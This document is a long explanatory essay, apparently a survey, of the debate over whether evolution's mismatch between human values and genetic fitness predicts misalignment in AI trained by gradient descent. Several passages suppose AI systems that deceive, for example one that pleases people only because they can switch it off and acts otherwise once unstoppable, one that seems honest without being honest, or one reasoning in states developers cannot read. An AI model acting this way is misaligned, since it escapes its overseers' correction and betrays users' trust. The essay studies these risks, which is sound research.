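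Cannell answered that selection also acts on individuals, groups and species, so a gene that does too much harm creates pressure for defences against it. In any case, he argued, humans are a success by every reasonable measure. That does not fully answer the objection, because a gene's share of its own species' gene pool does not measure how well the species as a whole has done, and Cannell's conclusion depends on the number of humans instead.

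### What people might do with more power

Cannell's critics also asked how long the success would last. Humans can increasingly decide what happens to their genes. They might rewrite their genes for traits they like, or move their minds onto computers, and be pleased with the result even though it would be a disaster by a measure that counts genes.

Cannell refused to count these possibilities as evidence, since they had not happened. He also thought it circular to support a prediction of AI doom with a history whose bad ending is also only predicted. One commenter replied that developers whose tools revealed their AI was plotting to kill them would have strong evidence of misalignment while everyone was still alive. Cannell agreed that observing an AI's mental states would count. That concession weakens his position, because people's wishes can be observed today, and many transhumanists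 say they would leave their biological bodies at the first opportunity. Cannell replied that most transhumanists would hate to see biological life end. He also suggested that a digital civilization might simulate enormous numbers of its ancestors, which would preserve the information in their DNA.

Part of the disagreement was about what counts as failure. A critic guessed that a future under human control would contain about 1% of the fitness it could, and called this a failure of alignment. Cannell called it a partial success, much as nobody thinks the richest people have failed at being wealthy just because they own a small fraction of all possible wealth. He counted only extinction or something near it as failure, and pointed out that MIRI warns about AI killing everyone, not about humanity getting less than 1% of the possible value.

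Cannell took part in *Are humans misaligned with evolution*, a follow-up dialogue from October 2023. A question under it applied his standard to a harder case, in which a single superintelligent AI takes control and cares about human welfare as much as a randomly chosen person cares about having as many descendants as possible. Cannell did not call this a success. He compared it to one medieval person taking over the world by magic, and estimated a 50% to 90% chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on IGF. He considered the remaining 10% to 50% chance of failure high.

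His optimism depends on power being spread among many AIs. If each AI has some concern for humanity and their other, selfish aims conflict, those aims should roughly cancel out and leave the shared concern. Humans have so far been in a similar position, since no one person has been able to impose their wishes on the whole species. The aims would not cancel out if the AIs shared one that conflicted with human interests, or if one AI gained overwhelming power. Another commenter thought that Cannell's argument was the circular one. If the risk from AI is real, humans are currently doing a bad job of securing their own survival, so counting them as a success assumes that the risk is small.

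One contributor to the discussion of *Evolution Solved Alignment* asked how often a learning algorithm that rewards some quantity X would, without special precautions, produce a mind that fails catastrophically at X. The contributor understood Soares to put the probability at perhaps 90% or more for AI. The contributor's own estimate was about 50% for the kinds of algorithm they expected, and they thought evolution was too different from AI training to help with the estimate.

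A separate question is whether a mind that wants something very close to X will keep producing plenty of X. A Sumerian who lived for the success of children and kin wanted something about as close to inclusive genetic fitness as anyone could without the modern concept. Cannell regards that as good enough. The contributor replied that the answer depends on the two goals, and that more power gives them more room to diverge. Soares's stronger claim depends on this question, which the number of people alive today does not answer.

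Soares expects similar goals to diverge because the best outcome by any measure tends to be extreme, and similar concepts differ widely at the extremes. Turner thought this argument proved too much. He imagined a copy of himself that shared all his values but also valued coffee at $40 a month. By Soares's reasoning, the two would be badly misaligned as soon as either gained great power. That seems wrong, because the copy would still look after what Turner cares about. The mismatch between parental love and IGF may be more serious, because a parent could go on loving a child who no longer had any genes.

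### Fitness as a measure of selection

Soares and Cannell both treat fitness as what evolution was optimizing. Sotala denies this, arguing that selection favours particular traits at particular times, and that fitness measures how strongly it favours them.

He illustrates the point with someone who breeds moths to be pale. One gene, which has a light version and a dark version, controls colour, and each moth has two copies. Of 100 moths, 36 have two light copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark copies, which makes 120 light copies and 80 dark ones. The breeder keeps every moth that looks pale enough: all 36 with two light copies, 36 with one of each and 8 with two dark copies. If each of these 80 moths passes on 100 copies of the gene, the next generation receives 5,400 light copies and 2,600 dark ones. The fitness of the light version is 5,400/120, or 45, and that of the dark version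 is 2,600/80, or 32.5. The breeder never aimed at fitness. The light version had higher fitness because the breeder wanted pale moths, and a gene version that produces any other trait a breeder favours will have higher fitness for the same reason.

Natural selection always works the same way, but the traits it favours keep changing. Dark peppered moths became common in England when soot blackened their surroundings, and pale ones returned when the air cleared. Selection can even lower the average fitness of a population. If some bushes in a thicket grow trunks, they shade their neighbours and spread. Once every plant is a tree, they shade one another and put energy into wood that could have gone into fruit, so each leaves fewer offspring than the original bushes did. Sotala concludes that there was no single objective for humans to abandon.

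Leo Gao, an AI researcher, accepted most of the biology but not the conclusion. He compared evolution to AlphaGo, a program that improved at the board game Go partly by playing against itself. A tactic may win games early in training and stop working once opponents learn to counter it, but the objective is still to win. Similarly, dark moths and pale moths each spread when their colour helped them survive and reproduce, so the changes have a common direction. Gao agreed that it would be odd to describe the breeder as optimizing for fitness. But the breeder chooses a colour and fitness follows from that choice, whereas in the wild the surroundings determine which colour survives.

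Sotala replied that AlphaGo's training always rewards the same end state, having more territory than the opponent. He compared evolution instead to a program that trainers reward for winning until it wins consistently, and then reward for losing. Bacteria can go through a similar cycle. Strains that make both a poison and its antidote spread by killing their rivals. Once only immune bacteria remain, making the poison wastes energy, so strains that don't make it take over. The antidote then wastes energy too, and once strains without it take over, poison-makers can invade again. Sotala's examples show that selection had no fixed target among traits, which is a reason not to treat fitness as a destination. But each stage of the cycle still spreads because it leaves more descendants at the time, so the examples don't remove the common standard that Gao describes.

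Sotala also argues that people still pursue what selection favoured in them. In his view, a desire for sex was never enough to produce descendants, because a baby dies without years of care. Humans also evolved desires to have children and to protect them, and these have always competed with other wants. He thinks people today are weighing the same desires in new circumstances. Foraging peoples, for whom children are a burden on the move, limited their families long before modern contraception. Sotala cites ethnographic reports that the Ache of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children, and that 54 of 141 births recorded during fieldwork among the Ayoreo of Bolivia ended in infanticide. Farmers, who can put children to work, have larger families. He also cites a 2022 survey in which 22% of respondents neither had nor wanted children, so the other 78% either had children or wanted them.

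If so, the analogy gives some reason for optimism about AI. Humans had many competing drives and still kept most of what selection favoured in them. Developers can hold an AI's training criterion constant and train only for concern for people, so Sotala would expect an AI to keep its values at least as reliably.

Gao objected that the original argument never required drives to change. He described an AI that wants to make tiny metal squiggles and pleases people only because they can switch it off. Its drive stays the same during and after training, but its behaviour changes once people can no longer stop it. A constant criterion would not reveal the problem, since pleasing people scores well whatever the AI's motive.

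In response, Sotala accepted a weak version of the argument but not a strong one. The weak version is that a drive can keep operating after it stops producing the results that made selection favour it, so an AI may stop pursuing its intended goal when conditions change enough. The strong version is that human history shows the AI's behaviour will probably become unrecognizable. Gao thought the weak version was enough. He argued that abstract drives such as curiosity and fear of death do not specify particular actions, so they can suddenly lead to new ones. For example, people eradicated smallpox out of motives that humans had long before anyone could eradicate a disease.

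Sotala thought the example supported him, because people in the distant past would have understood the doctors' motive and cheered them. If an AI extended its drives to new situations as recognizably as this, humans would generally be happy with the result. But modern and ancient people have the same basic drives, so it is not surprising that they would approve of each other's achievements. The example suggests that learned values can remain stable through great changes in ability. It does not show that those values matched the outer objective to begin with, which is what worries Soares about the human case.

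### Several objectives that fit the same history

Soares asked whether parents would feel that nearly everything of value was lost if their children moved from bodies with genomes to silicon. Most parents presumably would not, and Soares takes this as a sign that they do not care about inclusive genetic fitness (IGF). Turner's most far-reaching objection is that IGF might not require genomes. We cannot tell from our ancestors' history whether the outer objective counted only genes or any copied pattern of information, in DNA or in a computer, because the two never diverged in the past. If the objective was the broader one, a parent who welcomes digital descendants has not departed from it.

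Soares's post already contained an answer of sorts. He agrees that natural selection cannot want anything, and that it makes no sense to ask whether it wanted many descendants or many copies of a genome. But this does not reassure him, because he thinks that even if evolution somehow did demand that people keep their genes, people would not care. He expects an AI to regard its makers the same way. It might even notice that human wishes are too incoherent to count as clear goals, and carry on regardless.

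The ambiguity weakens any confident claim that humans failed at a definite task, since whether they failed depends on which description of the task one picks afterwards. It also supports the concern behind the analogy, because AI training leaves the same ambiguity when several goals would have earned the same rewards. But an AI's developers can say which goal they meant, even if the training data don't single it out, so there is a fact about whether the AI has departed from that goal. In the human case, someone has to supply the intention. A reader of Turner's comment suggested asking what a computer scientist who had designed evolution would have wanted, then admitted that this probably begged the question.

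### "The Evolution Argument Sucks"

"The Evolution Argument Sucks", a January 2026 LessWrong post by peralice, disputes, among other things, the idea that genes have the "goal" of making as many copies as possible of a particular molecule. If selection rewarded that, animals could raise their fitness by packing extra copies of their DNA into every cell, with very little downside. They generally don't, and human red blood cells even discard the nucleus that holds their DNA. The gene that matters for selection is the one described by Gregor Mendel, the founder of genetics, as a unit of inheritance that showed itself in traits such as the colour of a pea. Passing on such genes therefore just means passing on traits to new individuals.

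By that standard, the post argues, humans are somewhat aligned with fitness. Most people want a future with many people like themselves. When they fall short, it is often because of something nobody would call a goal, such as spending hours on short videos. The post also suggests that a stronger urge to reproduce might have left fewer people alive today, because our ancestors would have had less time for the activities that led to industry and a population boom.

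One reader objected sharply to the last suggestion, seeing no way to define or measure how much indifference to reproduction the industrial revolution needed. The number of babies people have is easy to measure, and by that measure humans do far better than chance but far worse than they could. The reader thought that whether to call this aligned or misaligned is a matter of interpretation, but would probably call an AI misaligned if it stood in the same relation to its training signal. The reader also considered evolution a bad analogy for AI training. In the comments, peralice agreed that this was the weakest part of the post but still thought it worth considering, since selection could easily have given people a stronger sex drive or made them more obsessed with babies, and did not.

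Another reader answered the complaint that evolution has no goals by pointing out that gradient descent has none either. The people who start a training run have goals, but the reader compared them to an imaginary alien who seeded Earth with the first self-copying molecule four billion years ago. The alien's hopes would not have affected what selection produced. Developers have more influence than the alien, since they choose the loss function and can change it during training. But the reply shows that a process without goals can still produce minds that have them.

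The post accepts the possibility claim, which Hubinger and colleagues illustrated with human evolution in 2019. It says the human case can support little more than that.

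## What each process changes: a genome or a mind

The fourth premise is that AI training resembles natural selection in the respects that matter. Pope's main objection to it is that natural selection changes a genome, whereas gradient descent changes the network that will act.

### Pope's objection

In his August 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*, Pope objected that comparing inclusive genetic fitness (IGF) directly with human values leaves out the step that produced those values. Evolution shaped the brain's learning process and the reward circuitry that steers it. These then combine with a person's experiences to produce that person's values.

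Someone who already knew all three would learn nothing more about a person's values by finding out what evolution had selected for. Pope calls this "screening off". Suppose engineers built an embryo with an ordinary human genome for some secret purpose, and an ordinary family brought up the child. The child would come to love much the same things as other children, regardless of the engineers' purpose.

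Pope therefore prefers to compare AI training with learning inside one human life. In both cases, rewards and experience change the same mind that acts.

Pope repeated the objection in October 2022, in the comments on Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. He compared evolution's influence on human values to trying to land a plane at a chosen airport by altering the shape of its fuselage before takeoff. Another commenter restated the point as a chain from a blueprint to an agent to the agent's behaviour, in which evolution works on the blueprint and machine learning works on the agent. Most of today's machine learning, the commenter said, has no equivalent of the blueprint. Pope agreed that this was the key mechanical difference. He thought it mattered even more because, in his view, our ancestors had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness for their values to attach to.

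By 2023 he had found a counterpart to the blueprint. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* he divides every learning system into three levels:

| What the level does | In a human | In an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the system learns | Connectome (the connections between neurons) | Weights (the network's parameters) |
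| Applies it to the present situation | Neural activity | Activations (the numbers the network computes for one input) |

Evolution changes what is in the top row, and gradient descent changes what is in the middle row. On this scheme, the closest parallel to evolution in AI development is the trial and error researchers use to improve training code.

Pope claims that genes do not set values directly, but he does not describe the newborn brain as a blank slate. He says that genes influence values through the reward circuitry. They also directly wire a small part of the brain, including the circuits that regulate heartbeat and probably the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove.

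### The two update rules

Gradient descent fits on one line. If w stands for all the weights of a network, each step replaces them with

w − η ∇L(w)

where L is the loss and η the step size. The weights that the step changes are the ones that will later produce the network's behaviour. If some of them encode a goal, and that goal affected the loss on the current data, the step changes them too.

Selection among genomes that grow into learning brains takes three lines:

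w(0) = D(g)

w(k+1) = w(k) + U(w(k), e(k); g)

p(next) = p × F(g) / F(average)

The first line describes growth: the genome g develops into a brain with starting connections w(0). The second describes learning. At each moment k the brain has an experience e(k), and a learning rule U adjusts its connections. The genome appears in this rule because it determines how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding. The third line describes selection. The share of the population that carries g is p, the average number of surviving children its carriers leave is F(g), and the average for the whole population is F(average). The selection rule leaves out sexual reproduction, which shuffles genes, and mutation, which adds new ones.

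Suppose a gene has two versions that differ only in how strongly sweetness triggers reward, and half the population carries each. Carriers of the stronger version average 2.2 surviving children and the others average 2.0. The population average is 2.1, so the share of the stronger version rises from 50% to about 52.4% in one generation.

One carrier may have learned to love the figs in a particular valley and to value the cousin who showed her where they grow. These attachments affect the third line only through the number of her children. Her children begin again at the first line with newly grown brains. They may learn the same things from her, but they do not inherit them with her genes. If her attachments led her to have fewer children, selection would make her genes less common without changing the attachments, whereas a gradient step on the same score would change the attachments themselves.

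Pope also pointed out in the October exchange that a learning brain can rarely get feedback from fitness. Differences in IGF take years or generations to show, while a brain learns from what happens within seconds or days. Even if genes could make a gain in fitness feel rewarding, the reward would come too rarely to shape much of anyone's thinking.

### Genome size and network size

Pope's other reason for preferring the comparison with human learning is the number of adjustable parts. Human DNA has about 3 billion bases. Each base is one of four chemical letters and so carries two bits, which makes roughly 750 megabytes. Yudkowsky and Soares give this figure in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and note that much of the DNA is repetitive. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in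 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they fill 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times the size of the genome. A human brain has around 100 trillion connections by common estimates, so a genome could not list them one by one.

Experience with neural networks indicates that the number of parameters strongly affects how a system learns. Pope concludes that a large network is more usefully compared with another large network, such as a brain, than with a genome. This is a reason to distrust predictions carried over from evolution, but it doesn't show whether having more parameters makes a mismatch between training and values more or less likely.

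Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the difference is large, and add that selection can build only a few bits of information into a population per generation. If half of all young animals die before breeding, selection contributes one bit, equivalent to the answer to one yes-or-no question. If seven out of eight die, it contributes three bits, equivalent to a choice of one from eight. Gradient descent calculates a separate slope for each of billions of parameters every time it processes a batch of text. Both sides therefore agree that evolution conveys much less information per step than gradient descent, but they draw opposite conclusions from this.

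### Concepts that genes cannot locate

Turner and Pope developed shard theory, which holds that values form as many separate tendencies, each active in certain contexts and strengthened by rewards during learning. Turner also argued in 2022 that the genome cannot access the concepts a brain learns.

The fear of death illustrates his argument. To wire in this fear, the genome would have to connect the concept of death to the circuits for fear. But a baby has no concept of death. It forms later, from stories, funerals and dead birds, and the neurons that come to represent it may differ from one child to the next. The genome was complete before any of this happened, so it cannot specify which neurons to connect. Even researchers who can read every number in a trained network find it hard to locate a particular concept.

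Genes can specify things with a fixed place in the body or a simple physical signature, such as the taste of sugar or the pain of a burn. Anything more abstract has to develop from these through learning. For example, soon after hatching, a gosling becomes attached to the first large moving thing it sees and follows it. Its genes don't specify what its mother looks like, but a crude cue and a short window of time are enough to attach it to her, because that thing is nearly always her. When the zoologist Konrad Lorenz took the mother's place, the goslings followed him instead.

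One reader of Pope's work doubted that the barrier is absolute and suggested that genes plausibly encode some high-level concepts, such as "snake". A built-in detector for long, winding shapes would be compatible with Turner's claim, because it would respond to a visual pattern without needing to find the concept of a snake that a person learns later. Still, the example suggests that some concepts are less accessible to genes than others, since genes can pick out old dangers with a regular appearance more easily than death or dishonesty.

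Gradient descent does not face this barrier. Suppose a network has formed a concept of honesty, spread over millions of weights, and this concept influences its answers. The loss then depends on those weights, so training changes them without anyone having to find them. The developers, however, are more like the genome. They cannot pick out the concept and set the training program to make the network care about it. They can only supply examples and scores, and the program makes whatever changes improve the scores.

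### Payor's reply

In the October 2022 comments, James Payor agreed with Pope that evolution and gradient descent differ but thought the comparison still held. He argued that a network has no separate part for its values that gradient descent could edit while leaving the rest alone. In his view, gradient descent, like evolution, makes whichever small changes slightly improve the result, regardless of how they do so.

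For example, a chatbot might give a customer a false answer and receive a high loss. The loss would fall if the chatbot came to care more about telling the truth, but also if it memorized the right answer to that question or learned to recognize the kinds of question that people check. Gradient descent changes all the weights at once in proportion to their slopes, and the slopes don't distinguish changes to values from other changes. Pope writes that gradient descent acts directly on an AI's values. This is true in the sense that it doesn't work through a genome, but it does not follow that the changes are aimed at the values.

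Payor expected training to build up a tangle of mechanisms that further training would not neatly reorganize. As tentative evidence, he said that language models easily learn to fill in missing text in the middle of a passage if they practise it from the start, but that it is difficult to retrain a finished model to do so. This example concerns a skill, not a goal, but it suggests that what a network learns early can affect how easily later training changes it.

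Pope disputed the picture of gradient descent as clumsy, but he still thought the main issue was that evolution worked through two levels, rather than efficiency or small steps. Values form within a lifetime, and evolution does not operate on that timescale, so it could influence them only indirectly. On his account, this explains why evolution did so badly at instilling a concern for fitness. But Payor had already granted that the processes differ, and his argument does not need two levels. If following local improvements in a score is enough to leave a gap between the score and the resulting values, AI training could produce that gap for the same reason evolution did.

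Pope's preferred comparison also contains a gap of this kind. He describes a button that would stimulate a person's reward circuitry as strongly as possible but kill a beloved relative. Most people would refuse to press it, because they have come to love the relative and do not pursue reward as such. Learning has changed their brains directly all their lives without making them reward maximizers. Pope is fairly hopeful about this because he thinks people's values have much in common with what they found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs, for example, is unlikely to want a future without any, even if they gain much more power. He therefore claims that direct learning produces values recognizably related to its rewards, which is weaker than claiming that the two match.

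### Mutating the weights themselves

Stephen Whitelam and colleagues made the similarity between mutation and gradient descent precise in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2021). Neuroevolution trains a network by random mutation. In the version they analysed, a program adds a small random number to every weight, recomputes the loss, and keeps or rejects the mutation with a probability that depends on how the loss changed. In the strictest case, it keeps a mutation only if the loss did not rise.

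They proved that when the mutations are very small, this procedure is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise added. If one averages over many independent runs, the noise disappears and plain gradient descent remains. In the strictest case the average movement per attempted mutation is

−(σ/√(2π)) × ∇L/|∇L|

where σ is the typical size of a mutation to one weight, and ∇L/|∇L| is the direction in which the loss rises most steeply. The reason is simple. About half of all tiny mutations raise the loss, and the program discards them. The rest move downhill to some extent, but they also move sideways at random. Over many attempts the sideways movements cancel out, which leaves a movement straight down the slope. Simulations by Whitelam and colleagues showed the same correspondence in shallow and deep networks with mutations of ordinary, finite size.

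The proof supports Payor's view that gradient descent takes no more account of inner workings than mutation does. Critics cannot refute the evolution argument just by pointing out that gradient descent calculates slopes while mutation makes random changes, because the two processes can produce the same result.

But the proof does not refute Pope's objection, because it involves only one level. The program mutates the weights w, scores the network that has those weights, and keeps the weights. In human evolution, mutations change the genome g, and each generation then grows and trains new brains. If the theorem applied to genomes at all, it would show that selection resembles slow gradient descent on g, but it would not cover the learned connections of any particular brain. Pope argues that the learning in the middle makes a very large difference to how closely values follow the outer objective.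 A two-level proof would have to start from the three lines above and show that this learning makes no difference.

### Two inputs that always agree

A small example can test whether direct access to the weights is enough by itself to determine what a network learns. A program scores tutoring sessions using two inputs. The input x₁ is 1 if the pupil has understood the lesson and 0 if not, and x₂ is 1 if the pupil claims to have understood. The program multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

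score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

In every training example, the two inputs and the correct score are either all 1 or all 0. The developers want the score to reflect understanding, so they hope for w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.

Both weights start at 0, and the loss is the squared error. On an example where both inputs are 1, the score is 0 and should be 1, so the slope of the loss is −2 for each weight. With a step size of 0.1, both weights rise to 0.2 and the score becomes 0.4. The next such example raises the weights to 0.32 and the score to 0.64. Examples where both inputs are 0 change nothing, because their score is already right. The two inputs are always equal, so the two slopes are too, and the weights rise together until each reaches 0.5. The score is then 1, the loss is 0 and training stops.

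When a pupil who has understood nothing claims to have understood everything, the program gives a score of 0.5, but the developers wanted 0. Gradient descent had direct access to both weights at every step, with no genome or second learning process in between. It still did not find the intended rule, because any two weights that add up to 1 fit the training data perfectly. Even a weight of 0 on understanding and 1 on the pupil's claim would fit, and the program would then ignore understanding.

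The starting point decided which of these solutions training reached. If the weights had begun at 0.6 and −0.2, training would have raised each by 0.3, to 0.9 and 0.1, much closer to what the developers wanted. Random mutation of the weights would lead to the same solutions on average, but in any single run the weights could drift along the line where they add up to 1, because moving along it does not change the loss.

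Direct updates therefore do not remove the kind of ambiguity found in the maze with red doors. As a commenter on *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* pointed out, a designer can communicate the intended rule only through training examples, and it may not be obvious which unwanted rules the examples need to exclude. However, the tutoring example is much simpler than a language model and does not show how often real training data leave an ambiguity that matters.

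### Feedback after a divergence

The example also shows an advantage developers have over evolution. Once they notice the pupil who only claims to have understood, they can add that case to the training data with a correct score of 0. The only weights that then fit all the data are 1 and 0, and further training moves the program's weights to those values.

Pope notes that while a human brain learned, evolution could not supervise it, correct a reward that had gone to the wrong behaviour, or collect new experiences to deal with a problem that had appeared. It could only alter reward circuitry slightly in later generations, and only if the population contained a suitable genetic variant. AI developers, by contrast, can choose both the training data and the reward for each action.

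Zack Davis makes a related point in *The Standard Analogy* (2024), a fictional dialogue between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. Simplicia attributes the odd relation between human desires and fitness to sparse feedback. The only feedback was which genes became more common, so the drives that emerged depended on accidents of the ancestral environment. AI developers can supply billions of examples of the output they want for a given input, which leaves far fewer possibilities open.

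Doomimir accepts that training can determine behaviour well beyond its examples. He guesses that the shortest program that correctly does modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps round, like the hours on a clock) for all numbers below a googol would also be correct for larger numbers. He denies that this extends to goals. If a good future requires specifying 100 bits of an AI's goals correctly, the target is about one in a million trillion trillion possibilities, and he thinks present methods might get a few of those bits right. The 100 bits are an assumption in a dialogue, and Simplicia doubts that the target is so small.

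A second worry is that developers may not be there to give the feedback. Another commenter on Pope's essay argued that an intelligent agent will eventually leave its curated training data and meet new experiences in the world. From then on, its designers, like evolution, determine only the mechanism that produces its rewards, not each individual reward. Someone replied that an AI need not learn continuously after its release. Developers could record the cases it failed to predict, add them to a simulation and retrain it there in batches. This would preserve their advantage over evolution as long as the mistakes are visible and people survive them. The method would also fail if developers could not tell a good result from a convincing imitation, because they would then enter the wrong score for the cases that matter.

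### Breeding as a closer comparison

If deliberate feedback is the most important difference between natural selection and AI training, animal breeding may be a better comparison, as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested in 2022. He thought that humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely show both traits throughout the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of them carefully continued the programme, he thought it might break down only at abilities far beyond today's. Breeding acts on genomes, as natural selection does, so its success would suggest that a process that shapes minds only through genomes can still instil a chosen trait if someone watches the results.

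In *The Standard Analogy*, Doomimir gives examples of selective breeding that surprised the breeders. When people selected the chickens that laid the most eggs in their coop, they got aggressive birds that made their neighbours lay less. Experimenters who selected insects for small populations hoped the insects would breed less, but got insects that ate larvae instead. Simplicia replies that these results surprise only a breeder who has not thought carefully about what the selection rewards. A hen can lay more eggs than her neighbours by bullying them, so the breeders had rewarded bullying without intending to.

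In 2025, a MIRI staff member, speaking for himself, answered Christiano's suggestion with the example of tiger fur. Tigers hunt animals that cannot easily tell orange from green. Selection made tigers hard for their prey to see but did not constrain colour differences that the prey could not detect, so tigers are bright orange to human eyes. He expects AI training to shape the traits developers test and leave others unconstrained. He also thinks breeding dogs or humans is an easier case than training AI, because a breeder starts with a familiar animal whose basic nature is already in place.

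Davis objected that the argument gives too little weight to a bias toward simple solutions. Many strange functions may fit the training data, but research on neural networks suggests that gradient descent is much more likely to find simple ones. He thinks the danger is that developers choose data whose simplest explanation is not the behaviour they want, as in the tutoring example. The remedy there is better data, which would help much less if training picked unpredictably among all the functions that fit. The staff member agreed that the bias exists but did not think it was strong enough to remove the problem.

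### MIRI's answers on gradient descent

Yudkowsky briefly mentioned evolution's information bottleneck in *AGI Ruin* and said more about it in a 2023 interview on the podcast Bankless, which *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* quotes. He expected gradient descent to do "a weirder thing" than natural selection, because the narrow bottleneck had pushed evolution towards simpler solutions.

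Pope saw no particular reason to expect evolution to find simpler functions than gradient descent if both trained the same kind of network, and he noted that gradient descent already has a strong bias towards simplicity. He also questioned whether the comparison makes sense, because evolution searched for a simple learning process, which can produce a complicated mind. When Yudkowsky asked in the comments for the strongest part of the essay, Pope named a passage on whether AI systems improve themselves but wrote that he would most like a response on evolution. Yudkowsky's reply in that exchange dealt with self-improvement.

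In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the 2025 online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that gradient descent adjusts every one of an AI's parameters directly, while natural selection had to work through a small genome. They argue that this difference makes an AI less likely to develop humanlike values. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, but a short genome could not contain a full guide to when betrayal is safe. Genes that produced real friendship were a simple way to produce the appearance of it. They explain honesty in the same way. People had to seem honest in many situations before they were clever enough to work out when a lie would succeed.

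Gradient descent can train an enormous number of conversational patterns into an AI, so it can produce friendly behaviour in many separate situations without the shortcut of making the AI a friend. The supplement's *Human Values Are Contingent* (2025) applies similar reasoning to empathy. People can imagine another person's pain with the same kind of brain that feels their own, which probably helps explain why they wince when someone else gets hurt. An AI doesn't start with a humanlike brain to reuse in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the real history of empathy is probably more complicated.

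They conclude that raising AIs in simulated tribes would not produce human values if gradient descent did the shaping, even if the simulation copied the ancestral environment perfectly. They doubt that evolution itself would produce human values again if it started over from jellyfish. Most evolved animals didn't arrive at these values either; male lions, for example, routinely kill other males' cubs. They also think training on human writing does not solve the problem, because a system can predict friendly remarks without becoming friendly, just as it can predict what drunk people will say without becoming drunk.

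In what they call a wild guess, the authors also picture the minds that such a wide channel produces as huge collections of fairly shallow patterns that overlap and support one another, together with some deeper structures. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, computes one piece of text in roughly 500 sequential steps, about four in each of its 126 layers, with billions of operations running in parallel within those steps. The authors had 2024 models in mind and conceded in August 2025 that newer ones already seemed less shallow.

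This answer changes what evolution is evidence for. In the original argument, the human mismatch is a warning about AI because evolution resembles gradient descent. In the supplement, a difference between the two processes explains why humans ended up with friendship and honesty, and gradient descent's lack of a bottleneck is a reason for pessimism. The arguments are compatible, because the original concerns whether a mind will pursue its outer objective and the newer one concerns whether it will be kind. But the newer argument addresses the hope that AIs will become kind for the reasons humans did. Pope instead expects developers to reward the behaviour they want and correct the AI when it goes wrong, which requires neither tribes nor a small genome.

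To answer Pope, Yudkowsky and Soares must also claim that a network with ample capacity will tend to learn when to appear honest instead of learning to be honest. They allow that gradient descent has some bias towards simple solutions, and Pope thinks the bias is strong. If honesty is the simpler way to fit the training data, that supports his position. But if developers often reward pleasing falsehoods by mistake, the simplest pattern that fits the data may be to please the developers. We can't tell from the size of the human genome which of these is more common.

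### AI systems that learn on two levels

Pope's objection is strongest when all of an AI's learning happens through gradient descent. But language models also learn while they run. A model can pick up a new task from instructions in its prompt, and models that reason at length can work out things not stored in their weights. A critic of Pope's 2023 essay compared a model's long initial training to an evolutionary history and its work on a single prompt to a lifetime. More recently, another reader asked whether training models to produce very long chains of reasoning had made evolution a reasonable comparison again.

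One reply gave two reasons to doubt the analogy between evolution and AI training. First, training can adjust the weights based on what the model wrote at each step of its reasoning, as well as on whether the final answer was right, while evolution had no way to write an organism's experiences into the genome of its offspring. Second, the weights carry over from one task to the next, so a model begins each chain of reasoning with whatever it has already learned about human values, whereas every human brain has to start afresh.

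The person who gave this reply expected the first difference to shrink. Human language is unlikely to be the best medium for every problem, so developers may let models reason in internal numerical states that people cannot read. Gradient descent could still change the weights, but developers would find it much harder to see which reasoning steps deserved a reward.

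## Whether the learner could represent the goal

In his August 2022 essay, Pope argues that natural selection could not have given people the goal of inclusive genetic fitness (IGF), because nobody in the ancestral environment had the concept. This is a stronger claim than that selection had only indirect access to human values. If he is right, humans faced an obstacle that an AI trained on human writing does not.

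Fifteen years earlier, Yudkowsky had written in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) that no human had an explicit concept of IGF before the twentieth century. The two men agree about this history but disagree about what it implies for AI.

### A trait that did not vary

Selection can only act on differences between individuals. A simple form of an equation by the geneticist George Price makes this exact. For a trait that children inherit unchanged from their parents,

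change in average z = Cov(F, z) / F(average)

Here z is how strongly a person values IGF, F is the number of surviving children they leave, and the covariance Cov(F, z) is positive if people with a higher z tend to leave more children. Suppose 10 people in a group of 100 have a z of 1 and leave 2.2 children on average, while the other 90 have a z of 0 and leave 2.0. In one generation the average z rises from 0.10 to about 0.109. But if nobody can think about fitness, z is 0 for everyone, so the covariance is 0 and the average z stays at 0 no matter how strong the selection is.

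Mutation, the usual source of new variation, could not have helped much here. A mutation might have made its carriers likely to adopt fitness as a goal if anyone explained it to them. But nobody could explain it, so the carriers would have behaved like everyone else and had no more children than others did.

Selection adjusted people's reward circuitry, but only according to how that circuitry worked with concepts their ancestors could learn. In a comment on So8res's October 2022 post, Pope wrote that it would be an "enormous coincidence" if the same circuitry also led people to value inclusive genetic fitness once they could learn about it.

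Turner gave Pope a version of the argument based on how values form. On his account, reward strengthens the thoughts that seem to have led to it, so a person who never thinks about fitness cannot come to value it. Children learn early what lollipops and people are, so they can easily form values around both.

### The cost of an innate concept

Selection might have avoided this problem by building the concept into the brain. Hubinger and colleagues explained in 2019 why the concept would have had a high description length, meaning roughly that it would have taken a lot of information to specify in full. Early humans could not infer from their senses that DNA existed or how their actions affected their fitness, so the genome would have had to specify a model of DNA and of the many things that influence reproduction, with no help from experience. A model of food or pain can be far shorter because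 a child's own experience fills in the details.

Even an agent that knew the definition of inclusive genetic fitness would do badly at maximizing it without knowing the causes of reproductive success. According to *Thou Art Godshatter*, biologists have only recently understood the full range of these causes, which include exchanging favours over time and displaying qualities that are hard to fake.

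The essay accepts that an animal born with all the necessary knowledge could exist in principle. It would need no appetite, because it would know that starving prevents reproduction. But animals had been learning from rewards for millions of years before any of them could plan far ahead. When planning evolved, it was much simpler to direct it at the existing rewards than to rebuild the system around fitness. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a human engineer, who would have stated the goal explicitly and let the planner work out the rest. AI developers can't quite do this, because they train networks and cannot write a goal directly into the weights.

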